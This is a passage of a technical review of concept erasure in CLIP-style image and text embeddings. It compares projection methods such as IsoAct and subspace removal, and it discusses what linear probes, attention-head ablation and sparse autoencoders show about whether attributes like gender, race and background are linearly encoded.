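Park and colleagues measure both what a probe can recover from CLIP's image embeddings and how well the edited embeddings still match text, which none of the comparisons above does. They use ViT-B/32 and compare their own method, IsoAct, with others, including the subspace removal of Zhao and colleagues.

For a unit direction u that predicts the attribute, IsoAct replaces each embedding's component along u with a neutral value, then rescales the perpendicular part so that the embedding still has length one. The neutral value comes from images whose attribute is hard for a classifier to predict. Park and colleagues applied the edit to CLIP at full strength, so every embedding ends up with the same component along u. With a single direction, as for gender, this deletes exactly the same information as projecting out u and rescaling the result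 to length one.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of newly trained linear probes on FairFace. The figure in brackets is the percentage of the original text-to-image retrieval performance on Flickr30K that remained, averaged over recall at 1, 5 and 10.

| Park and colleagues | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.2 (100) | 39.7 (100) | 29.9 (100) |
| Subspace removal | 54.8 (99.4) | 16.1 (98.9) | 18.6 (98.7) |
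| IsoAct | 65.7 (100.0) | 20.3 (99.3) | 13.2 (98.9) |
| Shuffled labels | 50.1 | 14.6 | 14.8 |

Subspace removal kept about 99% of retrieval performance while bringing the performance of the gender and race probes close to the level for shuffled labels. IsoAct kept slightly more retrieval performance but leaked more gender and race information. It did better on both measures only for age. Keeping embeddings at length one, as IsoAct does, therefore brought little benefit here. Subspace removal changed the average length by only 1% to 5%, and users can correct this by rescaling.

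The choice of direction probably explains IsoAct's gender leak better than the type of edit does. For a two-valued attribute, IsoAct finds only one direction, essentially the one that best classifies the training images. As in the example with the directions (1, 4) and (1, 1), deleting that direction usually leaves part of δ behind. Zhao and colleagues' procedure also uses classifier directions, but it can repeat the search and delete several directions.

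The probes in this test were weak. They predicted gender with 77.2% accuracy before any edit, whereas Zhao and colleagues reached 94.7% on FairFace with the same version of CLIP. Park and colleagues trained their probes on only 3,500 faces and did not try nonlinear probes. The true leakage after either edit is probably higher than the table shows.

Park and colleagues also adapted a method that trains a network to compress and rebuild the embeddings, which did far more damage. It kept only about 1% of retrieval performance, yet a probe still predicted gender with 65.1% accuracy. In addition to the usual damage from nonlinear erasure, its output was evidently no longer aligned with CLIP's text embeddings.

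The 99% figure also helps to interpret Lian and colleagues' results. In their Flickr30K test, plain projection kept only 93% of recall at 5, even though they had replaced words such as "man" and "woman" in the captions with "person", so the searches did not specify a gender. Both studies projected out a subspace, but Lian and colleagues removed whole prompts from the text embeddings, while Park and colleagues edited the image embeddings, removing directions learned from labelled faces. This suggests that the larger loss came from what the prompts contained besides gender rather than from projection itself. The comparison is only approximate because the tests used different versions of CLIP and different captions. Park and colleagues also learned their directions on FairFace and did not run a gender probe on the edited Flickr30K images, so some of the retained performance may reflect gender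 information that the edit failed to remove.

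## What the failures say about linear separability

When a linear probe predicts gender from CLIP embeddings with 95% accuracy, it may seem to follow that a projection can remove gender. But the probe's accuracy shows only the first of four things that must be true for a text-defined projection to remove an attribute cleanly:

- Readable: a linear probe can predict the attribute.
- Compact: one small subspace holds all the information about it.
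- Nameable: text prompts point to that subspace.
- Perpendicular: that subspace is at right angles to the direction that separates the classes.

*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, calls a representation of a concept complete if it contains everything relevant to the concept, and exclusive if it contains nothing unrelated. In these terms, a compact attribute has a small subspace that is complete. Being perpendicular to the class is a weak form of exclusiveness, because it concerns only one other property.

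### Why a readable attribute can fail the other tests

An attribute can be readable but not compact. Suppose the first of 512 coordinates is +1 for pictures with water and −1 for pictures with land. The other 511 average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 2 for water and 1 for land. A linear probe that uses the first coordinate is always right. After that coordinate is deleted, the squared length of the rest is about 2,044 for water and 511 for land, so a nonlinear probe still separates them almost perfectly. Deleting 100 more coordinates only lowers these figures to 1,644 and 411. (Rescaling to length one would hide this pattern, but not a similar one in which each group varies more in a different half of the coordinates.)

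A concept can be linearly separable in image embeddings even if text prompts don't identify the direction that separates it. Suppose pictures of water and land have the embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their captions have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A linear probe trained on the pictures is always right, but the captions give the direction (0, 1), and projecting it out leaves every picture's embedding unchanged.

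The background can also be linearly readable when its direction is not perpendicular to the bird's. Suppose the background shifts an embedding by (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the bird shifts it by (0.8, 0.6) or (−0.8, −0.6). For an embedding (x, y), the score 3x − 4y is 3 for one background and −3 for the other, whichever bird is present. But the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so removing the background direction leaves only 60% of the difference between the birds.

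The failures described so far therefore bear on different claims:

| Test result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| A nonlinear probe succeeds on unedited embeddings, but a well-trained linear one fails | Readable |
| Only a nonlinear probe succeeds after δ, the difference in group means, is removed | Compact, if the subspace is δ alone |
| Removing δ from one collection leaves the attribute linearly detectable in another | One direction for all settings |
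| A linear probe succeeds after a text-defined direction is removed, but not after δ is | Nameable |
| A refitted classifier gets worse at telling apart birds on the same background | Perpendicular |
| Only a frozen classifier gets worse | None of the four |

A linear probe that still works after an edit, as when Zhao and colleagues deleted one gender direction, confirms that the attribute is readable.

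### When a linear probe misses the attribute

Race in chest X-rays may be an exception to linear readability. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six medical image-text models. They took 8,950 X-rays from the test set of MIMIC-CXR, a public collection, and trained three classifiers on the image embeddings: a linear probe, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the labels of the most similar embeddings) and a neural network with one hidden layer. They kept all of a patient's images in the same part of the data split.

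The table gives each classifier's AUC in the order network, linear, nearest-neighbour. For two groups, AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Race | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.75 / 0.67 / 0.55 | 0.94 / 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.75 / 0.65 |
| Biovil | 0.70 / 0.45 / 0.54 | 0.88 / 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.76 / 0.54 |
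| Biovil-t | 0.67 / 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.86 / 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.65 / 0.62 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.82 | 0.84 / 0.87 / 0.77 |
| CheXzero | 0.69 / 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.93 / 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.80 / 0.82 / 0.55 | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.84 / 0.58 |

For race, the nearest-neighbour classifier performed close to chance on five of the six models, and the linear probe did so on Biovil and Biovil-t, but the network reached at least 0.67 on every model. An auditor who tried only the two simpler classifiers on Biovil would have concluded that its embeddings contained no information about race.

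The linear probes may have been poorly trained, so the gap between them and the network doesn't prove that race is encoded nonlinearly. Biovil's probe scored below 0.5 on race, and MedCLIP's did worse on sex than the nearest-neighbour classifier. Sourget and colleagues tuned the linear probe's learning rate, which suggests that they trained it by gradient descent, and this can stop well short of the best linear rule. Rescaling the coordinates and fitting a logistic regression to convergence would show how much of the gap remains when the probe is well trained. For MedImageInsight and CXR-CLIP, the linear probe did about as well as the network on all three attributes, so race is linearly readable in at least some of these models.

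A simpler explanation for the nearest-neighbour results is that the classifier uses distances, which depend on every direction at once, so it can miss an attribute that affects only a few. In CXR-CLIP, a linear probe scored 0.82 on race while the nearest-neighbour classifier scored 0.55. For the same reason, race, sex and age showed no clear pattern when Sourget and colleagues plotted the embeddings along their two directions of greatest variation.

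An attribute that a network can predict need not influence a diagnosis. Sex was the easiest attribute for the network to predict, but the models' diagnostic accuracy differed more between age groups than between women and men.

### Whether one direction works in every setting

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish readability from two stricter kinds of linearity. Both are defined on pairs of images that differ in only one attribute, such as a clean room and the same room when dirty. Directional linearity means that the differences between the paired embeddings all lie along one line. Additive linearity means that the differences are all the same vector.

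Either would make the attribute compact. If the clean and dirty versions of every room differ only along one direction, projecting that direction out makes their embeddings identical. No probe, however powerful, could then tell clean rooms from dirty ones, as long as the rooms were alike in all other respects.

Sonthalia and colleagues tested directional linearity in 46 image encoders for ten changes, such as clean to dirty, young to old, and two to three. Each change appears in several visual settings. For example, the number three appears as a handwritten digit, raised fingers, dots, and rendered spheres. Since real photographs rarely come in exact pairs, they matched each image with a similar one that had the other value. They then measured the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. Because each image is used once, that average equals δ for the setting regardless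 of how the images are matched.

This study provides some of the best evidence both for and against linear encoding. Within a setting, the differences agreed more than chance predicts in 99.1% of 2,530 tests. Between settings, they did so in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests. The type of change mattered a great deal:

| Change | Tests between settings above chance |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
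| Foggy to sunny | 85.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

The age test was demanding because it compared faces with hands. CLIP also did better than an encoder trained on class labels. CLIP's directions from two to three agreed more than expected by chance in all 12 comparisons between settings, while the other encoder's did so in only four.

Directions learned in different settings agree more than chance would predict, but far too little for projecting out one to remove the difference in another. In CLIP, the differences between pictures of two and three fingers have an average cosine of 0.74 with the direction for fingers and 0.11 with the direction for dots. Dividing 0.11 by 0.74 gives a rough estimate of 0.15 for the cosine between the two directions. The same calculation gives 0.15 to 0.41 for the other pairs of number settings, and 0.26 to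 0.51 for cleanliness in carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms. Removing the direction learned in one setting would therefore leave 86% to 99% of the mean difference in another. Small samples lower these cosines somewhat, and the cleanliness test used only 30 images per group in each setting.

A user could delete one direction for each setting, but would have to know the settings in advance. The ten changes did not include gender or a change from land to water, so how well those directions transfer has not been measured.

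### Why a few attention heads are not a small subspace

An attribute might look compact because only a few parts of the network seem to produce it. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* examined a ViT-L/14 model with 384 attention heads, using 25,416 FACET photographs of people in 42 occupations. For each head and occupation, the researchers averaged the head's contributions to the image embedding and compared that average with text embeddings for the occupation and for demographic groups. They then replaced the contribution of each of the most suspect heads with that head's average over all images.

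For gender, this selected four heads in the last four layers. The researchers measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the predicted occupation doesn't depend on gender and 1 if the dependence is as strong as possible. Switching off the four heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Switching off random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381.

The effect was much larger for doctors. Before the edit, the model classified 78.2% of female doctors as nurses and 13.4% as doctors. Afterwards the figures were 55.3% and 29.6%. One head in the final layer accounted for 87% of the drop in V for this occupation.

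Accuracy rose by 7.6 points for doctors but fell by 5.4 points for nurses. The researchers conclude that the edit moved bias from one occupation to another. The drop in accuracy for nurses does not by itself show a wider gap between women and men. Among craftsmen, however, men were recognised more often before the edit and women more often after it. The share of women recognised rose from 31.6% to 41.1%, while the share of men fell from 41.5% to 38.6%.

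For age, switching off three heads lowered V only from 0.224 to 0.222. Among guards, the occupation with the most age bias, V rose from 0.238 to 0.247. The study leaves open whether age is spread more widely through the network or whether its text prompts failed to find the right heads. There was also less age bias to remove, since age differences were significant in only seven occupations, compared with 19 for gender.

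The comparison with random heads favours the chosen heads, because the researchers tried 2,400 combinations of two thresholds and kept the one that gave the lowest V on the same photographs, but did not choose the best random set in the same way. Random sets of four heads varied by about 0.002 in gender V, so the best of 2,400 such sets might lower it by 0.007, well short of the 0.019 reduction from the chosen heads. For age, the random sets averaged 0.226 and varied by 0.001, so selection alone could produce a result near 0.222. The gender effect is therefore probably real, but the age effect could be an artefact of the search.

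Even if gender is concentrated in four heads, it may not be confined to a few directions in the embedding, because a single head can contribute along many directions. Many heads can also contribute along the same direction. The final-layer head appeared on both the gender and age lists, and switching it off alone raised V for age among guards to 0.252. Removing a whole head to target one attribute can therefore affect another.

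### Why better accuracy does not prove erasure

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* used text to choose among directions that came from the images. The method finds 50 perpendicular directions that capture much of the variation in the image embeddings, rotates them so that each image depends mainly on a few, and treats each direction as a concept. For Waterbirds, the researchers wrote descriptions that combined birds and backgrounds, and marked a concept as spurious if its best-matching descriptions shared a background but named different birds. They then rebuilt the image embeddings without those concepts. This method relies less on the text than text-defined projection does, because the descriptions are used only to pick the right concept from a list of 50.

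| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Average accuracy | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.8% | 38.1% | 46.7 |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5% | 39.0% | 46.5 |
| Rebuilt without background concepts | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 |

The reported 22.6% gain in worst-group accuracy is therefore in percentage points, and the relative gain is 59%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 concepts added only 0.9 points, so nearly all the improvement came from leaving out the background concepts.

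Zero-shot accuracy can't show that the background is gone. With two classes, the decision depends only on the image embedding's component along the difference between the two class prompt embeddings. The space has 512 dimensions, so information about the background can remain in the other 511.

For example, let an embedding be (b, g, g), where b is +1 or −1 for the bird and g is +1 or −1 for the background. A classifier that uses only the first two coordinates, with score b + 1.5g, is wrong whenever the bird and background disagree. Deleting the second coordinate leaves a score of b, so accuracy in the worst group rises from 0% to 100%. The third coordinate still identifies the background perfectly.

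On the other two datasets, accuracy alone reveals little about the effect of removal. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with 182 classes, removing concepts linked to location raised accuracy from 6.2% to 18.8%. But recall averaged over the classes was 0.6%, about what guessing gives, so the gain probably came from a few common classes. On CelebA, where the study treated eyeglasses as the spurious attribute, removal raised worst-group accuracy from 74.2% to 75.1%, but rebuilding from all the concepts had already reached 74.9%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was 3.2 points after rebuilding and 7.5 after removal.

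### When images and text both encode a property but do not match

In CLIP, which colour belongs to which object is a real example of a property that is readable but not nameable. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) studied pictures of two coloured objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. A linear probe on the image embeddings identified the colour of a given object with 96% accuracy on colour-object combinations absent from its training data, compared with about 12% for guessing. A probe on the caption embeddings had 100% accuracy.

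Yet when CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right only 56% of the time, and on two sets of animal pictures only 51% and 50%. Both encoders therefore represent which colour belongs to which object, but direct comparison of their embeddings doesn't recover this information. Koishigarina and colleagues improved the matching by training a linear map for the text embeddings, which supports the idea that image and text directions can correspond without being parallel. Matching colours to objects is harder than matching a single word such as "female", so this result doesn't show that gender prompts fail in the same way.

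Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, looked for shared directions across a much wider range of content. They trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions from each of four models, including CLIP. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned list.

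Their results support linear structure for common content. For SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP, 512 of the 4,096 directions carried about 99% of the total weight. When they trained the autoencoder five times, these 512 stayed nearly the same, with an average similarity of 0.92. The average over all 4,096 was only 0.16, so directions for rare content such as yaks are much less stable. A stable direction doesn't show that an attribute is compact, however, because it can recur in every run and still hold only part of the information about that attribute.

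Almost all the weight also fell on directions that were active for images or for text, but not both. This doesn't necessarily mean that the word "lake" and a photograph of a lake use different directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues offer a possible explanation: the autoencoder keeps only the highest-scoring directions, so a small difference in average scores can make a direction appear almost exclusively in images even if it barely helps distinguish images from text. Many of the directions were nearly useless for telling the two apart. The researchers also found pairs of directions, one for images and one for text, that pointed similar ways and became active for matching inputs. Words can therefore point near the right image direction, but the study doesn't show that they come close enough for projection.

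### Whether attribute and class are perpendicular

In theory, a model that handles unusual combinations of concepts well should have perpendicular concept directions. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider concepts with two values each, such as landbird or waterbird and land or water. They train linear classifiers on only some of the combinations, using gradient descent and a cross-entropy loss. They prove that if the classifiers are right on every combination, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on, then each embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the difference vectors for different concepts must be perpendicular.

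In such a model, projecting out the background would remove it completely and leave the difference between the birds intact. But a model that fails on waterbirds over land may not meet the theorem's ideal conditions.

Uselis and colleagues measured how closely CLIP, SigLIP and the image-only model DINO match a linear structure. Their main tests used computer-generated or controlled images in which properties such as shape, colour and position vary independently. Sums of one vector per concept explained 40% to 60% of the variation relevant to the concepts, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models in which these sums explained more of the variation also did better on new combinations of concepts. The results support partial linear structure, but at least 40% of the relevant variation remains unexplained.

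The evidence for perpendicular directions is stronger. The average cosine between directions for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. At a cosine of 0.12, removing one concept's direction would leave another concept's difference vector with more than 99% of its length.

That average may not apply to the attributes people most want to remove. Shape and position are unrelated in these test images, but waterbirds and water often appear together in the photographs and captions that CLIP learned from. The prompt similarities for Waterbirds suggested an overlap of 0.35 to 0.7, which would leave 94% to 71% of the difference between waterbirds and landbirds.
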